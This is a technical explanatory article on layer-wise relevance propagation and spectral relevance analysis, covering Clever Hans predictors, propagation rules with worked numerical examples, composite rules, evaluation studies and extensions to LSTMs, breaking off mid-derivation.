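# Layer-wise relevance propagation and spectral relevance analysis: explaining the predictions of neural networks and support vector machines

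## What the two methods do and the models they explain

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. It divides the model's output score among the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review, by working backward through the computation that produced the score. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) compares the explanations that LRP produces for many predictions. LRP dates from 2015 and SpRAy from 2019. Largely the same researchers developed both methods, most of them at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin.

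The two methods address a weakness in the usual way of judging a classifier, a model that assigns inputs to classes. Developers measure its accuracy on a test set, which is data they kept out of training, but accuracy counts right answers regardless of how the model reached them. The test set also tends to come from the same source as the training data, so it can share spurious correlations, which are links between an input feature and a label that hold in the dataset but not in the task. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that this happens often, so that accuracy stays high throughout development and can drop sharply on data from elsewhere.

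Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained neural networks to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays and then blacked out parts of the images. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs left. Networks trained and tested on images with a whole rectangle around the lungs removed still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) A simple baseline that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60. Some of this performance may be legitimate, since some conditions leave traces outside the lungs, but pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Speech data have similar problems. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues classified Alzheimer's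 disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent segments of recordings.

A spurious correlation can make a model look better. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech, and the AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Anyone choosing between the two models by score would have picked the one that detected coughs. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that even foundation models with billions of parameters remain vulnerable to spurious correlations.

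This kind of failure is named after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioners knew the answer and 3 of 31 when they did not. In *Clever Hans*, he traced the success to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head at the right number of taps. An ordinary test set leaves the cue in place, as a questioner who knows the answer does.

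A Clever Hans predictor is a model that is right on test data because it relies on a spurious correlation. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, a classifier that recognised photographs of horses by a source tag in the corner. In an appendix to the preprint, Lapuschkin and colleagues grant that enough testing could in theory expose such a model. In practice, nobody can test every variation of an input, and test sets are often small and unrepresentative, which is why researchers are interested in examining the computation itself.

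### Three kinds of model

LRP treats a trained model as a function f that takes an input x (a list of numbers) and returns a score f(x). A positive score is evidence for a class such as "horse", a negative score is evidence against it, and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty.

A neural network computes its score in layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the neurons that feed it by weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function g:

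aⱼ = g(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the output, or activation, of neuron i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from i to j, and bⱼ is the bias. The function g is often the rectifier, max(0, t), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Neurons that use it are called ReLU neurons. In a convolutional network, which suits images, each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears in the image. Pooling layers in between reduce each neighbourhood of activations to one number, such as the largest. The last layers combine everything into one score per class.

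The long short-term memory network (LSTM) handles sequences such as sentences, one element at a time. Its central part is a memory cell, whose content (the cell state) carries over from step to step:

new cell state = input gate × signal + forget gate × old cell state

The input gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the signal passes into the memory. The forget gate sets how much of the old content remains, and when it stays close to 1, the first word of a review can count as much as the last. A third gate scales what leaves the cell. The network computes each gate and each signal from weighted sums of the current input and the cell's previous output. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, reduce these steps to weighted sums, products of a gate and a signal, and accumulation over time. The products are harder to explain than the weighted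 sums, because a product doesn't split into separate terms that can each be traced to a source.

A support vector machine (SVM) scores a new input by comparing it with examples from its training data:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x)

Each xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), αᵢ is its weight, learned in training, and b is a bias. The kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. Most training examples typically have a weight of zero and drop out of the sum; the rest are the support vectors. An input that resembles the positive support vectors more than the negative ones gets a positive score.

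For images, engineers usually computed local features first, i.e. short descriptions of the shape, texture or colour of many small regions, and then summarised these in one vector of fixed length. The SVM received this vector instead of raw pixels. In the "bag of words" approach, the vector records how the local features relate to a vocabulary of typical ones, the visual words. A Fisher vector replaces the vocabulary with a statistical model, a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and records the direction in which the image's features would shift the mixture's parameters. LRP can be applied even though the SVM itself has no layers, because the pipeline as a whole has them, running from pixels to local features to summary vector to score.

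### Relevance, heatmaps and conservation

A relevance score is the share of a model's output that an explanation assigns to one input or one neuron. In an image classifier, a pixel's score is positive if the pixel is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. A heatmap shows the relevance scores of all inputs for one prediction as colours over the image or text.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the scores of each image by its largest absolute score before colouring the heatmap. The heatmap of an uncertain prediction can therefore look as vivid as that of a confident one. They recommend a common scale across images when the relative size of the scores matters.

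The scores must also add up. If Rᵢ is the relevance of input i, then

Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x)

and the same total must hold in every layer between the output and the input. This requirement is conservation. Arras and colleagues liken it to Kirchhoff's first law, by which the electric current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. They add that in practice it holds only up to what the biases absorb, together with the small constants that keep the formulas from dividing by zero.

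Because relevance is conserved, each score is a part of the output, and scores can be summed over regions. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, compared the relevance inside and outside the box around an object. For "airplane", most of the relevance lay inside the box, while for "chair" and "sofa" the surroundings mattered much more.

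### Contribution and sensitivity

Before LRP, the common way to explain a prediction was to take the gradient of f, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each input. LRP aims to measure how much each input contributed to the score. A linear model is enough to show the difference.

The linear function f(x) = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃, with weights 2, −1 and 5, gives an input with values 3, 1 and 0 a score of 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. The contribution of each feature is its input times its weight, so the contributions are 6, −1 and 0, which add up to the score. The sensitivity of each feature is its weight alone. By that measure the third feature is the most important, with a weight of 5, even though it is absent from this input and adds nothing to the score.

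Samek and colleagues show the same thing on a real network. For a picture of a scooter, the sensitivity heatmap marks parts of the empty street, because motorbike-like shapes placed there would raise the score, while the LRP heatmap marks the scooter. Both heatmaps are correct. Someone who wants to change a prediction needs the sensitivity, but LRP is the method for investigating a suspected Clever Hans predictor, because it shows what produced the model's actual score.

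A linear model applies the same weights to every input, but a non-linear model does not. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for iris species: the linear version uses sepal width for every flower, while the non-linear version uses different combinations of width and length from one flower to the next. An explanation therefore has to start from the individual prediction. The gradient at that point is also a poor guide because its noise carries over into the explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, where the network's score for "barbell" changed far more slowly from frame to frame than its gradient did.

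Input times weight has a limitation too, because it gives no relevance to an input whose value is zero, and zero is often just a convention. In the video games that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, the black background has the value zero and would have received no relevance whatever its role, so they used a different formula in the lowest layer.

### A set of constraints, not a formula

In a deep network, the contributions cannot be read off a single sum, so Bach and colleagues calculate them one layer at a time. The output neuron starts with a relevance of f(x). Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and the portions must add up to the original amount. A neuron's own relevance is the sum of the portions it receives from the neurons above. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a heatmap. The procedure requires no retraining and no labels for individual pixels.

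A propagation rule determines how large each portion is. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, so different procedures can satisfy the definition and give different results. This generality let them cover two different families of model from the start. In the 2015 paper, they derive formulas for kernel classifiers on bag-of-words features and for multilayer neural networks, and test them on photographs, handwritten digits and a network that others had trained to recognise 1,000 categories.

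However, conservation guarantees very little, and the same paper gives a counterexample. It assigns each input a share of f(x) in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. In the linear model above, the contributions 6, −1 and 0 have absolute sizes 6, 1 and 0, so the scores are 5 × 6/7, 5 × 1/7 and 0, or about 4.3, 0.7 and 0. These add up to 5, as conservation requires, but the second feature, which lowered f(x), now appears as evidence for the class. Under this formula every nonzero score has the same sign as the prediction, so no heatmap could show evidence both for and against the class.

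Bach and colleagues prefer to give each input its own term plus an equal share of the bias. Without a bias, this correctly gives relevance scores of 6, −1 and 0. A bias of 3 raises the model's score to 8 and changes the relevance scores to 7, 0 and 1, so the feature that counted against the class now looks neutral and the absent feature has a positive score. Even this better formula therefore includes a choice that the model does not determine, and relevance scores that add up correctly are not enough to show that a heatmap is faithful, i.e. that it reflects what the model computes.

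Even a faithful heatmap explains only one prediction, and nobody can read thousands of them carefully. SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups the heatmaps of a whole dataset by similarity, so a person can inspect a few typical strategies instead of every image.

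## How relevance is passed back through a convolutional network

To explain one prediction, a program first runs the network forward and stores every neuron's activation. The user picks a class to explain, which need not be the highest-scoring one. The program sets the relevance of that class's output neuron to its score, normally the raw score before conversion into probabilities, and sets the relevance of every other output neuron to zero.

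The backward pass then divides this relevance layer by layer. If the message Rᵢ←ⱼ is the portion that neuron j sends to neuron i in the layer below, the two conditions in the definition of LRP are

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ and Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

These two conditions are enough for conservation. The messages between two layers add up to the upper layer's total relevance when grouped by sender, and to the lower layer's total when grouped by receiver, so the two totals are equal. The backward pass stops at the pixels. A colour pixel has three input values (red, green and blue), so *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to implementing LRP, adds up their three relevance scores before drawing the heatmap.

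The propagation rule determines the size of each message. Bach and colleagues start from the forward pass, in which neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, from which neuron j computes its activation. The basic rule, LRP-0 (LRP-z in some papers), uses the same proportions on the way back:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

### A worked example

The following network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases:

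h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂

The input (1, 2) gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and a score of 5, so the output neuron starts the backward pass with a relevance of 5. It received 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂. The basic rule therefore gives h₁ a relevance of 6 and h₂ a relevance of −1.

In the forward pass, h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so it passes a third of its relevance (2) to x₁ and two thirds (4) to x₂. Neuron h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, a total of 1, and it passes −2 to x₁ and +1 to x₂. The relevance passed from h₂ to x₂ is positive because h₂ lowered the score and x₂ reduced the input to h₂. The relevance scores are 2 − 2 = 0 for x₁ and 4 + 1 = 5 for x₂.

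The basic rule gives x₁ a score of zero, even though x₁ feeds both hidden neurons. While both neurons are active, f simplifies to 2.5x₂, so a small change in x₁ doesn't affect it. In ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule always gives the same scores as gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. But the larger change of setting x₁ to zero switches h₂ off and lowers f from 5 to 4. By that test x₁ did contribute to the output, and other rules give it a positive score.

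### Convolution, pooling, normalisation and biases

For a whole layer, Montavon breaks the rule into four computations:

1. Run the layer forward to get the sum zⱼ of every upper neuron.
2. Divide each upper neuron's relevance by its sum: sⱼ = Rⱼ / zⱼ.
3. Send the results back through the weights: cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ.
4. Multiply by the lower neuron's activation: Rᵢ = aᵢcᵢ.

Step 3 is the same operation that deep-learning software uses to compute gradients for training. A program can therefore use the gradient routine of any linear layer without handling each connection individually.

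A convolutional layer is linear, so the propagation rule applies unchanged, and each neuron passes relevance back only to the patch of inputs it connects to. Stopping the backward pass early gives a coarse relevance map of the image, which gets finer with each further layer.

A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. Once Rⱼ is known, the messages depend on what went into neuron j, and Bach and colleagues point out that the non-linear function g no longer affects them. g had its effect one layer higher, where the size of aⱼ helped to determine Rⱼ. A neuron that the ReLU switched off has zero activation, so it contributes nothing to the next layer and gets no relevance under the basic rule. The rule doesn't require g to be differentiable, so it also works for step-like functions that have no useful gradient.

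Max-pooling passes forward only the largest activation in a neighbourhood, but there is more than one way to pass relevance back through it. Bach and colleagues treat max-pooling as the limiting case of a generalised mean, which gives all the relevance to the largest activation. Montavon instead treats it as average pooling in the backward pass, so each activation gets relevance in proportion to its size. For a neighbourhood with activations 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first approach gives all the relevance to the 4, and the second gives the 4 only half.

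Local renormalisation layers, found in some older image networks, are harder to handle because they divide each activation by a quantity that depends on its neighbours, and the result does not split into separate contributions. Bach and colleagues suggest approximating such a layer with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces it with a linear function near a chosen point. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* develops this kind of extension and tests it on three image datasets. Batch normalisation, which later networks use, is easier to handle. After training, it only multiplies and shifts each channel by constants, so a program can fold it into the weights and biases of the neighbouring convolution before passing relevance back.

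The biases are the main reason why conservation is only approximate. Under the basic rule, the messages from neuron j add up to

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

If a neuron's inputs contribute 4 and its bias is 1, the sum is 5 and the neuron passes on four fifths of its relevance. With a bias of −1, the sum is 3 and the neuron passes on four thirds, more than it received. Bach and colleagues mention that the difference can be spread over the inputs. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that leaving the bias out of the denominator restores exact conservation. Montavon's code keeps the bias in the denominator, so two programs can both implement the "basic rule" and produce different numbers for the same network.

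LRP explains a prediction with one forward and one backward pass. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues compared its speed on a graphics processor with that of two other methods. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the score, while integrated gradients averages the gradient over many versions of the input. On VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, LRP produced 204 explanations per second, integrated gradients 5.8 and occlusion 2.4. An LRP explanation took about three times as long as a prediction. At these rates, explaining 50,000 images takes about four minutes with LRP and almost six hours with occlusion. Analyses of whole datasets, such as SpRAy, depend on this speed.

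### The main rules and their purposes

The basic rule has a numerical weakness. If a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the messages become enormous. Contributions of 10 and −9.99 add up to 0.01, so the neuron would send 1,000 times its relevance to one input and −999 times to the other. The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

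Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the two factors shrink to about 9.9 and −9.9, but ε also absorbs some of the relevance. A very large ε absorbs all of it. In the small network, using ε = 1 in both layers gives relevance scores of about 0.42 and 2.92, which add up to 3.33. ε absorbs the other 1.67, half in each layer.

Some researchers set ε in this rule so low that it only prevents division by zero, which makes the rule practically identical to the basic one. Others make ε large enough to act as a filter, weakening the messages of neurons with small sums much more than those of neurons with large sums. Montavon scales ε to the typical size of the sums in each layer, so that one setting can be used throughout a network.

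The gamma rule (LRP-γ) deals with cancellation differently, by increasing the positive weights:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

The term wᵢⱼ⁺ equals the weight wᵢⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and k runs over the neurons that feed into j. Without biases, the rule conserves relevance exactly. When γ = 0, it is the basic rule, and negative contributions count less as γ increases.

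Samek and colleagues explain why the gamma rule makes heatmaps steadier. When a ReLU neuron's sum rises from just below zero to just above it, the neuron's slope jumps from 0 to 1, and a gradient-based explanation jumps too. The gamma rule replaces this jump with a ratio, the neuron's actual sum divided by its sum with the increased weights. The ratio rises gradually from zero as the neuron becomes active, so a barely active neuron has less influence on the explanation. For h₂, whose contributions are 2 and −1, the ratio is 1/3 when γ = 1.

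*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* adds that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, brings the relevance scores closer to Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output when that feature is added, over all possible orders of adding the features. In the small network, if absent features are set to zero, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 4.5. The basic rule gives (0, 5), and γ = 0.25 gives about (0.64, 4.36), which is closer. But γ = 1 overshoots, giving (1.21, 3.79), so increasing γ helps only up to a point that depends on the network.

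The alpha-beta rule (LRP-αβ) treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

The superscripts mark the positive and the negative part of each contribution, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of those parts. No fraction can exceed 1, so the messages stay bounded without ε. The parameters α and β set the weights of the positive and negative evidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions.

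Papers differ on the sign of β. Bach and colleagues (2015) put a plus sign before it and require α + β = 1, so the setting that others write as α = 2, β = 1 has β = −1 in their notation. A setting copied from one paper may therefore need the sign of β changed in software that follows another. The 2015 paper also gives α = β = 1/2 as an example. In its notation, when a neuron's relevance is positive, this setting also assigns positive relevance to inputs that lowered the neuron's activation.

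For the small network, α = 1 and β = 0 sends all the relevance of 5 to h₁ and none to h₂. The inputs then get 1.67 and 3.33. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ passes on twice its relevance because it has no negative contributions to offset the doubled positive part. The relevance scores then add up to 15 instead of 5, unless the program handles such neurons separately.

Even where both positive and negative contributions are present, setting α = 2 and β = 1 can triple the total absolute value of the scores at each layer, because positive and negative scores cancel only when added together. This may be why the better setting depends on the network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image network, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

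The lowest layer needs different treatment because its inputs are pixel values, for which zero is only a convention. The flat rule ignores both values and weights and divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ / (number of inputs of j)

The w-squared rule ignores only the values:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ² · Rⱼ

It suits inputs that can take any real value. With either rule, a black pixel can get relevance, and adding a constant to all the pixel values doesn't change how the layer divides its relevance.

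Montavon uses a third option for pixels, the zᴮ-rule, which makes use of their known limits. If l is the lowest possible value and h the highest, each pixel's contribution is

(xᵢ − l)wᵢⱼ⁺ + (xᵢ − h)wᵢⱼ⁻

where wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Both terms are zero or positive. The second means that a dark pixel counts as evidence if a bright one would have lowered the neuron's sum. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the heatmap for a "3" marks two bars in the empty background next to the digit, where ink would have turned it into an "8".

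Applied to the same network and the same input, the rules give the following scores:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.64 | 4.36 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Basic, then w-squared in the lowest layer | 2.06 | 2.94 | 5 |
| Basic, then flat in the lowest layer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The share of x₁ ranges from zero to half, although the model and its prediction are the same in every row. Five of the six rows add up to exactly 5, so we cannot use conservation to choose among them. A heatmap depends on the rule as well as the model, and a reader who does not know the rule cannot separate its effect from the model's.

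### Composites

Early applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. Later ones mostly use a composite, which applies different rules to different layers. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, report that this practice spread because the heatmaps looked better, although no one had measured the benefit. A composite usually applies the basic rule, or the ε-rule with a very small ε, to the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers, and the flat rule or the zᴮ-rule to the pixels.

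Each rule avoids a problem that another would cause in the same layers. Near the output, the explanation must distinguish between classes, which the alpha-beta rule does poorly. Suppose the small network had a second class with the score 2h₁. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs would get relevance in the ratio 1 to 2 for both classes, because the rule gives no relevance to h₂, the only neuron that distinguishes them. The basic rule gives (0, 5) for the first class and (2, 4) for the second. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph of a dog and a cat. With the alpha-beta rule in every layer, the heatmaps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" highlight the same regions, while with a composite each heatmap highlights the correct animal.

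In the convolutional layers, the basic rule produces heatmaps that are a fine scatter of positive and negative points. The rule is close to gradient times input, so it picks up the noise in a deep network's gradient (an effect called gradient shattering). Rules that favour positive contributions avoid this noise. Using the flat rule in the lowest layer then makes the heatmap independent of how the pixels are encoded. Extending the flat rule to the first few layers makes the heatmap coarser, and if it is used for all the convolutional layers, the heatmap shows only roughly where the object is.

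No single composite has become standard. For VGG-16, Montavon uses the basic rule in the three fully connected layers, the epsilon rule in the upper six convolutional layers, the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 in the next six, and the zᴮ-rule in the first. In a photograph of a castle, this composite marks the castle's outline as evidence for "castle" and a traffic sign as evidence against it. The choice is different for text classification, where Arras and colleagues report that a small ε works well in convolutional networks.

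### What measurements of rule choice found

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the practice on two networks and two collections of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They ran CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, many of which show several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on 50,000 images from ImageNet, with one labelled class per image. For each heatmap they calculated how much of the positive relevance lay inside the box. The table gives the average for objects that cover at most a quarter of the image, where hitting the box by chance is least likely:

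| Rule | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2, β = 1 and flat | 0.307 | 0.397 |
| Composite with α = 1, β = 0 and flat | 0.301 | 0.347 |
| α = 2, β = 1 throughout | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| α = 1, β = 0 throughout | 0.163 | 0.306 |
| Basic rule throughout | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.100 | 0.128 |

The composites did best on both networks. Among the single rules, the basic rule beat the alpha-beta rule on CaffeNet but lost to it on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this reversal to the greater depth of VGG-16 and to the alpha-beta rule's tendency to mark every object in a picture.

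Their figures are less uniform than suggested by their conclusion that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods. Over objects of all sizes on ImageNet, the composites with α = 1, β = 0 put 69.0% of the relevance inside the box, less than the 70.6% for the plain alpha-beta rule with α = 2, β = 1. For small objects, all the composites clearly outperform the single rules on CaffeNet, but only those with α = 2, β = 1 do so on VGG-16.

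The measure also assumes that the network relies on the object. If a network recognises horses by a source tag, a faithful heatmap marks the tag and gets a low score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this assumption by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially for small objects, which supports the assumption on average but not for every image. A rule that shifted relevance towards objects regardless of what the network used would also score well. The study is therefore good evidence that composites find the objects, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. Deletion tests address faithfulness more directly by measuring the effect of removing the highlighted pixels.

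### Reporting the choice

A published heatmap needs documentation because it depends on so many settings. In medicine, this subject has come up as part of a broader discussion of what developers should disclose. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, give guidance for models that analyse microscope images of tissue. For transparency, they ask for enough information to scrutinise, reproduce and monitor the system, such as the model's architecture and parameters, how the images were prepared, performance in different subgroups, and known failure modes.

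Innani and colleagues judge the explanation itself by whether it is faithful to the model, stable across scanners and tissue stains, and clinically plausible. They list LRP among the methods whose results are sensitive to differences between scanners, stains and institutions. They do not consider explanations strictly necessary in every case, and cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology that rated explainability as recommended rather than mandatory.

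Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of dividing a prediction among its inputs makes assumptions, and that authors should report them with the heatmap. For LRP, the main assumption is what they call the conservation rule, which governs how relevance is distributed through the network.

To reproduce a heatmap, a reader needs to know which rule was used, which layers it covered, the values of ε, γ, α and β, the sign convention for β, and how the program treated biases, pooling and normalisation. For the zᴮ-rule, the reader also needs the limits of the pixel values. All of this fits into a few lines of a methods section, and a link to the code can replace most of it.

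Software packages make this easier because they name and fix many of the settings. Zennit, a PyTorch library, provides the common rules and ready-made composites such as "EpsilonGammaBox". Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* describes an implementation for Julia that includes the bias in the denominator.

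## How the rules change for LSTMs

The rules for convolutional networks divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum. An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals at every step of a sequence, so it needs a separate rule for these products.

At step t, the network receives an input vector xₜ, such as the list of numbers that represents a word (its embedding), together with its own output from the previous step, yₜ₋₁. In the standard form that Arras and colleagues use, one step consists of six equations:

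zₜ = tanh(Wᶻxₜ + Uᶻyₜ₋₁ + bᶻ) (signal)

iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱyₜ₋₁ + bⁱ) (input gate)

fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠyₜ₋₁ + bᶠ) (forget gate)

oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒyₜ₋₁ + bᵒ) (output gate)

cₜ = iₜzₜ + fₜcₜ₋₁ (cell state)

yₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ) (cell output)

The Ws and Us are weight matrices, the bs are biases, and each product multiplies matching components. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a gate is always positive, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so a signal can have either sign.

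The first four equations each contain a weighted sum. The terms iₜzₜ and oₜ tanh(cₜ) are each the product of a gate and a signal. The memory cₜ accumulates over time, since each step adds a new entry, iₜzₜ, to what remains of the old memory, fₜcₜ₋₁.

### Passing relevance back through time

An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, but for LRP it helps to picture a separate copy of the cell for each step, joined in a chain. This "unrolled" network has no loops, so relevance can travel from the last copy back to the first. Suppose that the signal gets all the relevance of every product. For a sequence of n steps, the backward pass then runs as follows:

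1. The output layer passes the relevance of the class score to the final cell output yₙ.
2. The output gate gets nothing, so all of this relevance goes to the cell state cₙ.
3. The cell state divides its relevance between the new entry iₙzₙ and the old memory fₙcₙ₋₁, in proportion to their values.
4. The new entry's share goes to the signal zₙ, which divides it between the input xₙ and the previous output yₙ₋₁.
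5. The earlier cell state cₙ₋₁ gets relevance from both cₙ and yₙ₋₁, and the procedure repeats from step 3.

The weighted sums use the epsilon rule, usually with a small ε, and the activation functions pass relevance through unchanged. A word's relevance score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's components. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) describes the same chain and treats the output gate as part of the activation function. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) extends the approach from single neurons to whole paths through the LSTM.

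Older entries pass through more forget gates. If the signals depend only on the current input, Arras and colleagues' derivation gives the entry made at step t a relevance of

Rₜ = iₜzₜ · fₜ₊₁ · fₜ₊₂ · … · fₙ · (R / cₙ)

where R is the relevance of the final cell state. With every forget gate at 0.9, an entry made 20 steps before the end counts for only 12% of what it would count for if the network forgot nothing. At 0.99 it counts for 82%, and at 0.5 for less than a millionth. A heatmap may therefore show almost nothing for the beginning of a long text. This is faithful to the model, because the same fraction of the entry survives in the memory during the forward pass.

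### Four ways to divide a product

A gate of 0.8 and a signal of 0.5 give a product of 0.4, and setting either factor to zero makes the product zero. Gradient times input assigns the full 0.4 to each factor, which doubles the total relevance at every product. Arras and colleagues consider an earlier comparison of explanation methods, by Ancona and colleagues, inconclusive about LRP on LSTMs because it used ordinary gradients at the products.

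The table compares four rules that do conserve relevance. The gate is g, the signal is s, and R is the relevance that arrives at their product. In both examples, R is 0.4 and g is 0.8.

| Rule | Gate gets | Signal gets | Signal 0.5 | Signal −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | R | 0 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.4 |
| Proportional | R · g / (g + s) | R · s / (g + s) | 0.25 and 0.15 | 3.2 and −2.8 |
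| Absolute-value proportional | R · g / (g + abs(s)) | R · abs(s) / (g + abs(s)) | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.21 and 0.19 |
| Half each | R / 2 | R / 2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

The proportional rule is unstable when the signal is negative. With a signal of −0.7, the denominator is 0.1, so the rule multiplies the relevance by 8 for the gate and by −7 for the signal. Arras and colleagues had to use ε = 0.2 to stabilise this rule, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. In this example, the larger ε reduces the factors to about 2.7 and −2.3 but absorbs two thirds of the relevance.

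Taking absolute values removes the instability, but the rule still divides relevance by comparing the gate with the signal, which have different roles. When a gate of 0.99 multiplies a signal of 0.01, the gate would get 99% of the relevance, although it only lets the signal through. Also, a gate whose weighted sum is zero has the value 0.5, so every rule except signal-takes-all gives it relevance. The gate's relevance must then go to contributions that add up to zero, a case in which the basic rule fails.

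The result also depends on whether g and s are the values before or after the activation functions. In the example with a signal of 0.5, g and s are about 1.39 and 0.55 before activation, and using these values in the proportional rule would give the gate 0.29 instead of 0.25. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) rejects the values before activation because they have no upper limit, and applies an absolute-value rule to the values after activation.

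Some applied work skips the full backward pass through the LSTM. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) considers it beyond its scope and instead divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute input weights. This ignores the gates, the memory and the input values, so the proportions at the LSTM layer are the same for every input. The resulting heatmap is therefore not an ordinary LRP explanation of an LSTM.

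### The argument for giving the gate nothing

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) introduced the signal-takes-all rule, based on the intuition that gates regulate the flow of information. The 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues adds a mathematical argument from deep Taylor decomposition, which derives propagation rules from first-order Taylor expansions at each neuron.

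Let u be the gate's weighted sum and v the signal's weighted sum. The argument approximates the relevance of the product by

R(u, v) = σ(u) · tanh(v) · C

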